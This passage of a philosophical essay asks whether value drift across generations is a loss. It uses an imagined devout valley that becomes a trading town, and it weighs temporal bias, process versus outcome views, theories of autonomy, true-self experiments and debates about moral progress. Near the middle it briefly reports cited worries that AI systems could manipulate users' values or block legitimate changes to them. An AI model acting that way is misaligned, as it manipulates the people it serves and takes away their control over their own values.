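Suppose the devotion is worth 10 and the extra weight for existing is always 3. The devotion then counts for 13, so astronomy, at 12, isn't good enough to justify a change, but a third way of life, at 14, would be. If the valley takes up astronomy anyway, astronomy counts for 15, and there is no longer a case for moving to the third way of life, let alone for going back to devotion. The extra weight that gave the founders a reason to keep their values now gives their descendants a reason not to return to them. Bader observes that people would have to lament the replacement in advance but could be glad of it, or at least indifferent, afterwards.

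Bader also points out that Cohen's bias covers future things that will exist whatever we do. If drift is bound to replace the old values with one particular new set, both sets get the extra weight. When the weights are equal, they cancel out, and there is no special reason for regret. So Cohen's principle doesn't support Nesov's claim that the loss is real even when nobody can prevent it, and Nesov needs the comparison of whole futures to support that claim.

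Bader also asks what to do about existing things that are bad. The founders may have despised outsiders as well as loved God. Cohen's principle applies only to what is valuable, so it doesn't protect their contempt. But somebody has to decide which of the founders' values are valuable, and the founders and the townspeople would disagree. If there is a matching bias against existing bad things, it could even favor replacing the contempt with something slightly worse, and then replacing that with something worse again.

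Nebel's own objections to Cohen are more general. A pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to prolong it when a better one is available. Chalk drawings on a pavement are valuable too, and there is no reason to make them last for ever. Cohen's principle also can't explain why anyone should restore a valuable thing that has gone. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford becomes a Christian rock label and then has the chance to change back. A conservative would surely want it to, but a bias towards what exists would favour keeping the record label.

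Scheffler's principle deals better with these cases because it depends on what people are attached to, and attachments take time to form. Nebel suggests that people value kinds of pleasure more than particular pleasures. If humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, many would regret the loss of the old kind even if they felt better overall. Of his examples, this is the closest to value drift. Each founder's devotion dies with the founder in any case, and the sect wants that kind of devotion to continue in new people.

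But the principle depends so heavily on attachment that it offers little protection against slow change. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) explains conservatism partly by the pain of severing attachments. Over two hundred years in the valley, nobody suffered much of that pain. The grandmother missed the long services, her daughter missed them slightly, and her granddaughter had never known them. An invader who closed the chapel in a day would have caused far more pain. If this pain is the main reason for conservatism, gradual drift is less bad than sudden change, at least in this respect, although both can lead to the same future.

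Nebel thinks Scheffler's principle leaves too much out. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but believes he has some reason not to let them be destroyed. He thinks the same is true of great works that nobody appreciates and distant planets that nobody has seen. On his alternative, if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and so to preserve it when continuing to exist is good for it. A replacement can't make up for its destruction, because the replacement doesn't benefit the thing destroyed. The Nazi Party might have been better off surviving, but no one has reason to care about it for its own sake, so Nebel's principle gives us no reason to preserve it.

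This principle is probably the most convincing of the three when applied to people. It may also work for friendships, artworks and ecosystems, although Nebel admits that philosophers disagree about whether such things can fare well or badly. It doesn't work for a value considered as a ranking. A friendship may be better for lasting another ten years, but it's hard to see how a ranking could be better off for having more followers. So the principle could give the townspeople a reason to spare a struggling monastery, but not to keep believing what the monks believe.

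### Do the values of the dead still have a claim?

All three principles are weaker once the old values have no followers left. Yet people sometimes defer to wishes that nobody holds any longer, as when they carry out a will. So a founder might argue that the townspeople ought to give his values some weight even though none of them shares those values.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considered a version of this problem within a single life. We want some things only if we still want them when the time comes. A man who plans to have stew on Sunday, for example, wants it only if he still feels like stew then. But a girl may want to become a poet even if she later loses interest, because she would see that as a kind of failure. If she has no wish to write at fifty, though, it is hard to believe that she should write poems just because she once wanted to so badly. If a person's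 own past desires have so little authority over her, it would be surprising if the desires of long-dead strangers had more over the townspeople.

The founders' wish is of the second kind. They wanted their descendants in the valley to pray whether or not they felt like it. That explains why the wish still counts as unfulfilled after everyone has stopped sharing it, but it doesn't give anyone else a duty to fulfil it.

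Philosophers who believe that the dead have interests try to justify that duty. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in the 1980s that a betrayal after someone's death can harm the person who was once alive, because it makes it true that something they cared about was going to fail. On this view, closing the chapel harms the founders who laboured over it. The view is more persuasive when the interest concerns the dead person's own life and work, such as their reputation or the fate of a manuscript, than when it concerns how other people live. Respecting wills would make sense even if the dead had no interests, because the living want others to respect their own wills.

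The founders also came to the valley because they had rejected their parents' easygoing religion. If values bound people just as strongly after losing their last follower, the founders would have owed that religion the same obedience they now expect, and their parents would have owed it to someone else. The founders could reply that their parents were wrong and they are right, but then they would be relying on the truth of their values rather than on having once held them.

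A smaller claim is easier to defend. Nebel thinks we would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* if we could. The townspeople may have a similar reason to keep the founders' rule in the library and maintain the chapel, if doing so isn't much of a burden. They could do this without praying, and it would preserve the possibility that someone will take up the old life again. They might also learn something from it.

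### Valuing whatever later people like

Some people seem to avoid the problem by valuing any future that its inhabitants like. If that is all they value, they lose nothing when prayer or the wish to pray disappears, as long as the townspeople are content. This view is coherent, as the example of the father and his daughter's music showed.

Nesov's side called this a "fake simplified preference", like caring only about happiness or only about the absence of suffering. That is partly unfair, because a simple value isn't necessarily fake, and a few people may sincerely hold one of these. One way to test whether someone does is to have them compare two imaginary valleys whose inhabitants like their lives equally well. In one, people have friends, play music and argue about the stars, while in the other, each person sits alone all day pulling a lever and loves it. Someone who honestly doesn't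 mind which valley comes about has the simple value, but anyone who prefers the first cares about something besides whether people like their lives.

Bostrom's workers are a harder test of this value. While they hate the drudgery, their world rates poorly by it. Once they come to love the drudgery, the same world rates as highly as any world could, although the work is still pointless and the music hasn't returned. If only liking counts, it may also be easier to produce people who like whatever is there than to build anything worth liking.

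Many people who say that later generations should have whatever they like are probably being modest. They expect those generations to know more, and they don't want to impose their own mistakes. That is a sensible reason to leave decisions to others, but it relies on treating later people's preferences as evidence of what is good. We can test whether modesty is the reason by asking these people if they would be equally relaxed about later generations who knew less than we do.

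We can be generous to later generations without going so far. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) summarises one of Scheffler's later lectures, in which he bases a concern for our successors' survival and flourishing on our wish to sustain what we already value. A founder could similarly hope that his descendants flourish in ways he can't predict, and still be sorry that they don't pray. He needn't think that people who adore a lever are flourishing. Even the participant who proposed valuing whatever later people like required the change to be "honest", a condition that would be pointless if only their liking it mattered.

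## Does it matter in itself how the values changed?

The participant who wanted people's tastes to change "honestly" cared about the past as well as the future. To find out whether the past matters in itself, we need to compare two futures that differ only in their pasts.

Suppose the trading town could come about in two ways. In one, the founders' grandchildren visit a market town, see how people live there, quarrel with their parents for thirty years and slowly come to care more about prosperity than prayer. In the other, a cloth merchant who wants customers bribes the brewer to put a drug in the valley's beer. Overnight, everybody comes to care more about prosperity than prayer and gains false memories of a thirty-year quarrel. The drug does no other harm, and people can think and argue as well as before. The merchant and the brewer die soon afterwards without telling anyone. From then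 on, the argued town and the drugged town are identical, including in what people think.

On the outcome-only view, the two towns are equally good. Anyone who still thinks the drugged town is worse holds the process view. The example removes most of the usual reasons for hating manipulation. The drugged townspeople aren't pushed towards something bad for them, nobody is humiliated by finding out, and the manipulator doesn't try again.

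The towns still differ in one way, because both have a chronicle of the great quarrel but only the argued town's is true. People who value contact with reality could prefer the argued town for that reason, even if they don't care how values change. So suppose that a century later a fire destroys both chronicles, and nobody alive has any opinion about how their ancestors took up trade. If the drugged town still seems worse then, the reason has to be its past.

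Nearly everyone agrees that the merchant did something wrong, but the process view also claims that the merchant's act makes the later town worse or gives its values less authority. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Someone can condemn a builder for using slaves without thinking the bridge is worse, since it may carry carts as well as any other.

### The case for ignoring the path

Nesov treats sudden and gradual drift alike in *Value Deathism*, but his point is about speed, not honesty. A good argument can change someone's mind in an afternoon, while the schoolmaster who punishes questions may need forty years. Nesov could be right that speed doesn't matter even if manipulation does. But his reasoning extends easily to manipulation, because someone who looks only at the end result will see no difference between the two towns.

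A better reason for the outcome-only view is that our dislike of manipulation may be a habit that outlasts its purpose. Many people would refuse soup from a brand-new chamber pot, even though they know it's clean. Similarly, people who have learned that manipulators are dangerous may still feel uneasy about the drugged town after accepting, for the sake of argument, that the danger is gone.

Another reason is that most values have something ugly in their history. Suppose the founders' ancestors took up their religion because an invading army would otherwise have killed them. The founders know this and love God no less. If a bad origin made a way of life less valuable, hardly any way of life would keep its full value. A defender of the process view can answer that the invaders wronged those ancestors and that history would have been better without them. That is reasonable, but it gives the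 founders no reason to change how they live.

The founders' reference values may not distinguish between the towns either. Neither town prays, so a founder who cared only about prayer would give both the same score. Many founders would also care how the change happened. A father whose son leaves the faith after years of honest doubt may be heartbroken, but he would probably feel worse if a stranger had drugged the boy into leaving it. The faith loses a believer in both cases, so part of the extra grief is for what happened to his son.

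### What makes drift honest?

Nesov's side thought that anyone who valued whatever later people like had no need to ask for honesty as well. The two towns show why someone might ask for it. People like their lives equally well in both towns, so someone who only wanted future people to like their lives would be indifferent between them. The participant who proposed "honest value drift" presumably isn't indifferent. That person has a fixed value that includes a condition on how people came by their tastes. Later people needn't share that value, and the townspeople might not care at all how their own tastes came about.

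Another participant asked what "honest" means, which is a much harder question. To this person, value drift suggested a society's deepest values losing information at random. They would welcome a change in which people untangled their confused terminal values, learned more about how to achieve them, and negotiated their remaining disagreements. Someone else thought that education and argument are generally valid ways to convert people and that rearranging their brains isn't, but admitted that the line is hard to draw.

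These suggestions lead to different verdicts on the valley's original two centuries of gradual drift. Nobody lied to anyone, so the change was honest in the sense that it was free from manipulation. But nobody argued for it either. People sold some surplus grain because it was convenient, and their children grew up thinking this was normal. If honest change has to come from good reasons, much of the valley's history fails the test, as does much of the history of other societies.

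The proposal resembles a theory of property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished end-state principles of justice from historical ones. Under an end-state principle, justice depends only on how much each person has, while under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it. For example, it matters whether a man is poor because he is in prison for murder. Nozick defended a historical principle: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." The equivalent for values would be that whatever arises from our values by honest steps is acceptable.

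This principle is hard to believe as a complete account of good futures. People might come to think, through a long series of honest conversations, that the best life consists of sitting alone and pulling a lever. Someone who would be sorry about that future can't think that an honest history is enough to make a future good. Honesty is more plausibly one of several things that matter.

The comparison with property also fails in one respect. A man whose grandfather stole a farm can give it back, but restoring the drugged town's devotion would mean changing people again, probably against their will, and the people who lost that devotion are dead. So a bad history may justify regret about a society's values without justifying any attempt to reverse them.

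### Self-determined change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, gives a fuller account in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it happened, borrowing the idea of legitimacy from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. She avoids asking whether the new values are better, because a person's standard for judging changes along with their values, and it's unclear which standard should decide. Someone who becomes a parent, for example, might have good reason to do so only by the values they hold afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul, as Ammann reads her, accepts that such changes fall outside ordinary rationality. But Agnes Callard, another philosopher, argues that people can rationally work towards a value they don't yet hold.

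Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but his friend adores the music, and he suspects he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, goes to more concerts and eventually loves jazz as much as she does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. The techniques and drugs work on her. Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's troubling. Since both end up loving jazz, the difference can't come from the new value itself.

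This is close to the test with the two towns, except that Elsa is in a cult, which is likely to harm her in other ways. To isolate the process, we could suppose that the cult breaks up the next morning and Elsa goes home with nothing but her new record collection. Her case then seems much less alarming, though many people would still feel that someone had done something to her that nobody did to Daniel.

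Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination. Daniel chose to explore jazz and could have stopped at any point. He suspected early on that jazz was worth the effort, and Callard calls this suspicion a "proleptic" reason because it was based on a value he could so far grasp only dimly. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meeting, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that took control of the change away from her. On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person determines its course and the better they can slow, stop or redirect it.

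A third character, Finley, is harder to classify. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site starts recommending clips, and is obsessed with it a few weeks later. Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the site chose the clips mainly to make money, perhaps in a way that encourages compulsive viewing. Still, watching too many videos is very different from being in Elsa's cult. Ammann thinks the case is partly legitimate and partly not, and concludes that self-determination doesn't explain everything. She calls her account a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education.

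Requiring that people be able to change course seems sounder than requiring that they set the course themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change all the time without anyone deciding to change them. People often come to value an option more simply because they chose it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Adolescents care more about novelty and approval, and older people more about close relationships. Hunger and poverty push people towards whatever brings immediate relief. If a change had to start with a deliberate decision to be legitimate, very few of the changes in an ordinary life would qualify.

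Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing what their users want. They ask that people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and protected against manipulation, and that people would endorse on reflection. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann worries that an AI system could change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. A founder who burned every book from outside the valley would be guilty of the second, even if he meant to protect his children from manipulators.

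### Are they really the townspeople's own values?

Philosophers who study autonomy have argued for decades about the similar question of what makes a motive someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as someone who lives by reasons and motives that are their own, rather than the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces.

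Structural accounts look only at how the person's mind is organised when they act. Taylor Cyr explains that Harry Frankfurt's account is of this kind. According to Frankfurt, people can have desires about their own desires. An unhappy addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. A contented trader wants to make money and is glad to be the kind of person who wants it. Frankfurt thinks the trader acts freely because he identifies wholeheartedly with what moves him.

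The traders in the argued town and the drugged town have the same psychological structure, so Frankfurt's view implies that they are equally free, and he accepts this. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that, when assessing a wholehearted person's responsibility, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds only that the person's attitudes must fit together reasonably well.

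Critics object that a manipulator could supply the approval along with the desire. The merchant's drug does this, since people who drink it are pleased with their new interest in money. Requiring that the approval also be their own doesn't help, because then we need a test for that approval, and another test for whatever passes the first one.

Historical accounts add a condition about how a desire developed. In John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is roughly someone's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The lack of resistance also mustn't come from something that stops them from reflecting properly. The grandchildren who argued for thirty years pass this test. The others fail it, because they would have poured out the beer if they had seen the brewer at work on the afternoon before the change.

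Mele supports a historical view with cases of sudden reversal. An exceptionally kind woman has worked hard to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Most readers will be inclined to say that she isn't responsible for what she does, even though her mind now works like that of someone who became a killer through his own choices. Mele turns this reaction into a principle. Somebody is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

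1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators suddenly and radically changed the values, without the person's consent and through no fault of the person.
4. The change leaves the person either unable to bring themselves to act otherwise or able to do so only because of other values that the manipulators put there.

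The principle excuses people with a particular kind of bad history, but it doesn't require anyone to have a good one. Mele's reason is the imagined case of Athena, who springs into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values. He isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no history.

He also describes an implanted change that seems harmless. Phil is a kind man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly reverse this belief overnight. In the morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to deny Phil the credit just because surgeons gave him that belief. So tampering with someone's mind doesn't always undermine their credit for what they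 do afterwards.

All of this concerns responsibility, which is different from the value of a future. A man may be blameless for greed that someone put in his beer, and the greed may still do exactly as much good or harm to the valley as any other greed. But Mele's cases give an example of two matching minds that seem to differ in something important because of their pasts. If he is right about responsibility, it isn't absurd to say that two matching towns could also differ because of their pasts, though showing that they do would take a separate argument.

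### When nobody changes their mind

Daniel, Elsa and Mele's kind woman all start with one set of values and end with another. In a valley where values drift gradually over two centuries, that may never happen to anyone, because people can keep the values they grew up with until they die while each new generation grows up with slightly different ones. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early-life conditions shape people's core values, so a society changes as newer generations replace older ones.

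Neither Ammann's account nor Mele's handles upbringing well. A young child has no long-standing values for a manipulator to overturn, so Mele's principle doesn't cover a schoolmaster who indoctrinates children from the age of four. Children also don't determine their own upbringing, but if that made it illegitimate, every value parents have passed on would be illegitimate, including the founders' devotion. It would be just as odd to approve of everything adults do to children.

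A sensible solution is to judge an upbringing by what it allows children to do later. Parents who teach their children to pray but answer their questions and let them visit the next valley leave them able to change their values, whereas the schoolmaster who punishes questions does not. This extends Ammann's idea from a person to a community, and it explains why the same prayers can be part of a good upbringing in one house and a bad one in another.

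The extension weakens the case for the process view, because the ability to ask questions and change course is a feature of the later society. Someone who cares only about outcomes can value it too, and both towns in the test have it to the same degree. So when a change takes generations, people could find much of what they want from a legitimate process by examining the society at the end of it. The only objection based on process that remains is to whatever the merchant took from the people who drank the beer.

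### Counting the past as part of the outcome

A defender of the outcome-only view could say that this loss is part of the outcome too. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished an outcome in the narrow sense from a "comprehensive" outcome, which includes how it came about. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair but unwilling to rush over and grab it. He reasonably prefers being led there, even though he ends up in the same chair either way.

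Write a whole history as a pair (p, l), where p is how the values changed and l is everything that happens later. The founders' ranking V₀ can give a score to the pair instead of to l alone. On the outcome-only view, the past makes no difference to the score, so

V₀(argument, town) = V₀(drug, town),

and the same holds for any other pair of pasts and any other later state. Someone who holds the process view thinks that the left side can be greater.

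The argument by definition is just as sound if "future" means a whole history. V₀ can include the founders' wish that nobody trick their grandchildren, just as it includes prayer. So the claim that the process doesn't matter is a claim about what is worth valuing, and Nesov's side would have to defend it as one, because it doesn't follow from the definition of drift or the logic of ranking. The claim that the process does matter needs the same kind of defense.

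Rewriting the process view in this way doesn't preserve everything its supporters believe. In the earlier example, the trading town was worth 40 to the founders and the likely future without drift was worth 55. Suppose one mass drugging lowers an outcome's value by m. The trading town is then worth 40 if argument changed its values and 40 − m if drugging did. But the founders could also secretly drug their grandchildren, as the merchant did, to keep them devout, which would be worth 55 − m. By these scores, they should do it if m is 5 and refuse only if m is more than 15.

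Many people would say that the founders may not drug their grandchildren at all, whatever the scores. Nozick called such rules side constraints, because they limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals. Such a rule can forbid a founder from drugging one person even to stop the merchant from drugging ten. If we ranked futures by treating every drugging as equally bad, the founder should drug the one person. We could change the ranking so that each person gives extra weight to their own wrongs, but then we could use it only to decide what each person should do, not which future is better. I suspect that this conviction about how to treat people accounts for much of the support for the process view, and it can be correct even if the drugged town is no worse than the other.

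The size of m depends on whom the merchant wronged. If he wronged only the people who drank the beer, m is roughly the same whether the town lasts for fifty years or five thousand, so the longer the town lasts, the less m matters relative to everything else that happens there. m would grow with the town's lifespan only if the drug also made each later life a little worse. That is hard to believe, because the great-great-grandchildren grew up with loving parents, asked questions and made up their own minds as freely as anyone in the argued town. The process view is therefore most convincing as a claim about the generation whose values the merchant changed.

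### What if they would have agreed anyway?

A reader of Ammann's posts suggested that a change can be illegitimate and still acceptable. Someone might have to cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. They can't change course, but they approve of crossing now and would still approve if they knew more and had fully thought it through.

A person who knows about the bridge and chooses to cross it has largely determined what happens, so Ammann could call this legitimate. The case is harder when nobody asks for permission. Suppose the merchant secretly drugs the founder who condemned lending at interest, and the founder comes to accept lending without learning how credit works. Measured by his values on reflection, nothing has drifted, because good reflection would have led him to the same view. He might still be furious about how he got the opinion, even if he is glad to have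 it.

To answer his complaint, he would have to approve of how he came to hold the new value, not just of the value itself. He might do so. After full reflection, he might think that he was a stubborn old man who would never have visited a bank, and that the merchant did him a favour. The reason for caring about his self-determination was to respect his judgement, so it would be strange to insist on his behalf that the change was illegitimate, and there would be little reason left to object to the process.

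Ammann's reply to the reader is mostly practical. She doubts that each person has a single, coherent set of values on reflection, and points out that nobody knows what those values would approve of. She accepts the drawback that her standard forbids pressing a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She keeps the standard because she thinks giving it up would risk much worse results.

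That is a strong reason not to trust anyone who claims to know what we would agree to. But it's a reason about results, so someone who holds the outcome-only view can fully accept it. It doesn't show that the process matters in itself when the result is certain, as in the case of the two towns.

### Do people call a change authentic because they like the result?

People may think they are judging how a change happened when they are judging its outcome. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested a related idea in a 2014 paper on the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person, which people often contrast with a "surface self" picked up from society. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the 2014 experiments with 803 Americans. The original samples had 130 and 201 people.

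In the first experiment, participants read stories about someone who was "different from you in almost every way" and who had changed. Some changes were for the better, such as giving up corrupt business practices, some were for the worse, and some were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Each participant read four stories of each kind, said whether each change came from the person's true self, the surface self or neither, and rated how true the person was now being to their deepest self.

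On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. On the nine-point rating, good changes averaged 6.81, bad ones 5.23 and neutral ones 5.74. The difference was particularly large for alcoholism, where about 65 per cent of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse.

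The effect was smaller than in the original experiment. Whether a change was good, bad or neutral accounted for about 20 per cent of the relevant variation in people's choices, down from 39 per cent. The choices also didn't follow the pattern in every case. When a boss changed, more people chose the true self for the change for the worse than for the change for the better, although the ratings still slightly favoured the change for the better. Participants linked even bad changes more to the true self than to the surface self when they rated the two separately, giving them 55 and 48 on a scale from 0 to 100.

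The second experiment is more important for value drift because it concerns values that people disagree about. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how much a change came from something that had always been calling to the person from deep within. Some changes were conservative, such as an atheist becoming religious, and others were liberal, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality. The table gives the average ratings.

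| Direction of change | 414 liberal participants | 218 conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Each group saw more of the true self in changes towards its own values. The match between politics and the direction of change accounted for 35 per cent of the relevant variation in Lee and Feldman's study, compared with only about 4 per cent in the original experiment. Another experiment from this line of research was about a man who feels attracted to men and believes that this is wrong. Liberals were more likely to think that the desire belonged to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to think that the belief did. This makes it harder to use Frankfurt's idea of identification as a neutral test, because observers may use their own values to decide which part of a divided person is really him.

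The bias may even affect what people think somebody values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, by Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe, reports five experiments that follow up earlier studies. In those studies, researchers gave participants the same basic information about a person's state of mind and varied only what was relevant to a moral judgement, yet participants' answers changed. The five experiments indicate that people tend to believe in a true self that calls everyone to be good, and that this belief affects their views about what a person values, whether the person is happy and whether they deserve praise.

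These findings don't show that people care only about outcomes. The stories in Lee and Feldman's experiments didn't say how the change happened, so participants had to guess. They might have assumed that a drinker stops after a lot of thought and that a sober person starts because of bad company. In that case, they were judging the process, which they had inferred from the outcome. Other research offers some evidence for this. When liberals and conservatives explained why somebody supported the rival ideology, both gave less weight to the person's own agency and more to their surroundings. A better experiment would describe the process and the outcome separately, and pair good and bad processes with both good and bad outcomes.

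In Ammann's example, Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste. If most people object to Elsa's change and not to Daniel's, as Ammann expects, their objection can't simply be dislike of jazz. The experiments give more reason to distrust judgements about real history than about this example, because in real history the process is uncertain and people have strong feelings about the result. Theories of autonomy face a similar danger. Some philosophers hold that people under heavy constraints by others are not autonomous, even if they freely chose those constraints. By this standard, the founders, who chose a life of strict obedience, would not count as autonomous. Critics reply that this reserves the word for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable.

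A founder who thinks the market town seduced his grandchildren can check that judgement by imagining the reverse case, in which a trading town's grandchildren visit a monastery, quarrel with their parents for thirty years and take up prayer. If he would call that a change of heart rather than a seduction, he is objecting to the values his grandchildren ended up with, not to how they came to hold them.

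## Can the way values changed show whether they improved?

People who judge value drift only by its outcome can still use how it happened as evidence. A founder who cared only about how the valley turned out would still want to know how his grandchildren came to love trade, because he can't see two hundred years ahead and may be unsure whether their new values are better than his own. He would have more reason to trust the change if they had argued about it for thirty years than if a merchant had drugged their beer.

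Suppose the founder starts at even odds that a change in values is an improvement. He thinks better values spread by argument 60 per cent of the time and worse ones only 20 per cent. When he learns that argument spread his grandchildren's values, he should multiply the odds by 60/20. This moves them from 1:1 to 3:1 and raises the chance of an improvement from 50 to 75 per cent. The table adds invented figures for two other ways values can spread.

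| How the values spread | Share of better values that spread this way | Share of worse values that spread this way | Chance that the change was an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Growth or conquest | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Deception or pressure | 10% | 50% | 17% |

He learns nothing here from growth or conquest, because a valley with fertile soil or strong weapons passes on whatever values it holds. Argument is informative only because better values spread that way 60 per cent of the time and worse values 20 per cent. In a region where the most persuasive people are swindlers, worse values might also spread by argument 60 per cent of the time, and thirty years of debate would leave him at even odds.

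How people's values changed is useful evidence of whether they improved only until we know how things turned out. Someone who already knew everything about life in the town changed by argument and the town changed by a drug would learn nothing more about how good life is there from hearing about the merchant's trick. Real people never know that much, so they have good reason to ask whether trickery changed their values.

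The founder also needs some reason for choosing 60 and 20. *Value evolution*, an online essay, argues that nobody could have evidence that values have improved, because a society that thought other values superior would already hold them. That objection doesn't apply when values are judged against a fixed standard. If the founder's standard is the values he would hold on reflection, he can look back at the times he changed his mind. Perhaps the opinions he formed after learning something survived when he learned more, while those he took from a sermon rarely lasted. If his standard is moral truth, he has no such record and has to assume that argument works in ethics roughly as it does in subjects where people can check the answers.

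### Did better arguments win in the past?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks values have improved. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that history is evidence for moral truth and that people have been slowly discovering it. By "liberal" values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing needless violence and coercion.

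Huemer cites many changes as evidence. In small-scale societies, between 10 and 30 per cent of deaths were killings by other people. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval authorities executed people for stealing cabbages, and Aristotle classed capturing slaves as a kind of hunting. Today no country's law permits slavery. No government in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

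Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that this wasn't chance. The changes fit together, since they all express equal respect for persons. They have gone in one direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. He lists nine issues, including war, torture and women's suffrage. As a rough calculation, if each had moved at random in a liberal or an illiberal direction, the chance of all nine going the same way would be 2 in 512, or about 0.4 per cent.

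That figure overstates the case, because the nine issues aren't independent. People who campaign for one reform often go on to campaign for another. Someone looking back also chooses which issues to list, and tends to choose those on which the past looks worst. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that such hindsight and a Western perspective explain part of the apparent trend. He also points to counterexamples, such as the genocides and world wars of the twentieth century, but accepts that enough of the trend remains to need an explanation.

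Chance can also produce what looks like progress. If a society's values take one random step each year, their typical distance from any earlier position grows with the square root of the time elapsed. People who judge the past by their own values will therefore find their ancestors of four hundred years ago about twice as wrong as those of a hundred years ago, even though nothing guided the steps. Hanson's *Beware Moral Fashion* describes a related illusion, in which a new fashion gains followers as if it had some lasting advantage, then gives way to another with no net gain. A few decades of movement in one direction could be fashion, but several centuries of it on many issues are harder to explain that way.

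Huemer also describes how better values could spread without anyone being especially wise. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. Their views rarely differ much from those of the people around them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought an atheist's oath was worthless. Once people had accepted Locke's kind of toleration, the next reformers could extend it. Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they reason better than their opponents and more of them are writers, professors or leaders.

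Only part of this supports Huemer's conclusion. If reformers reason better, that would help good values more than bad ones. But fame and good prose help any idea a writer takes up. Huemer himself quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola praising war, and all three were gifted and influential. In the founder's terms, influence raises both the 60 and the 20.

### Learning or getting richer?

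Hanson replied to Huemer's paper in *Testing Moral Progress*, soon after it came out. He argued that if people are learning moral truths, their views should change fastest when they get the most new information. They should also learn from one another across the world, so moral learning can't explain much of the difference between societies at any one time. He also argued that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend.

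This last point follows from how a perfectly rational person would treat evidence. If p is their confidence in a claim today and p′ is their confidence after the next piece of evidence, then the average value they expect for p′ before seeing that evidence must equal p. If they expected it to be higher, they would already have a reason to be more confident.

For example, one of the founder's grandsons is 50 per cent sure that lending at interest is harmless. He is about to visit a bank, and such visits point to the right answer three times in four. The visit will move his confidence either up to 75 per cent or down to 25. As far as he can tell, the two are equally likely, so his expected confidence after the visit is still 50 per cent. But if lending really is harmless, he has a three in four chance of moving up, and the average is 62.5. Across many people and questions, rational learners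 will tend to move towards the truth, and a historian could see that trend afterwards.

So Hanson's argument rules out only trends that rational people could have seen coming. Someone in 1900 who noticed a century of movement towards equality, and thought it came from learning, should have immediately adopted the values it was heading towards. Huemer can answer that real people are too attached to their culture to move more than a little at a time. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, since most other theories would also predict slow movement held back by custom.

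Hanson's own explanation is wealth. He draws on studies that measure how values vary between nations and use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many differences. One of the two main dimensions is closely related to national wealth. Richer nations score higher on it, and nations move up it as they get richer, unusually fast if their wealth jumps unusually fast. Hanson says this dimension accounts for many of the changes on Huemer's list.

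Huemer rejected the idea that prosperity makes people liberal, partly because rich aristocrats in the past often oppressed everybody else. Hanson answers that a whole society's wealth can have effects that a person's own wealth doesn't. For example, richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, while richer people within a society spend a smaller share. Similarly, people who hold the values typical of rich nations aren't, on average, richer than other people in their own nation.

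This pattern is good evidence that wealth and values are connected. It can't show whether the new values are better, because a rise in wealth could lead people to good values or bad ones. It also doesn't rule out that people changed their values because they learned something. In a rich society, children stay at school for longer and adults have more free time to discuss things, so wealth might change values partly by giving people time to think. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare societies that got equally rich but differed in how freely their members could discuss things. Hanson also doubts that the world's values have converged. They have changed, but it isn't obvious to him that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

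### Sympathy and self-interest

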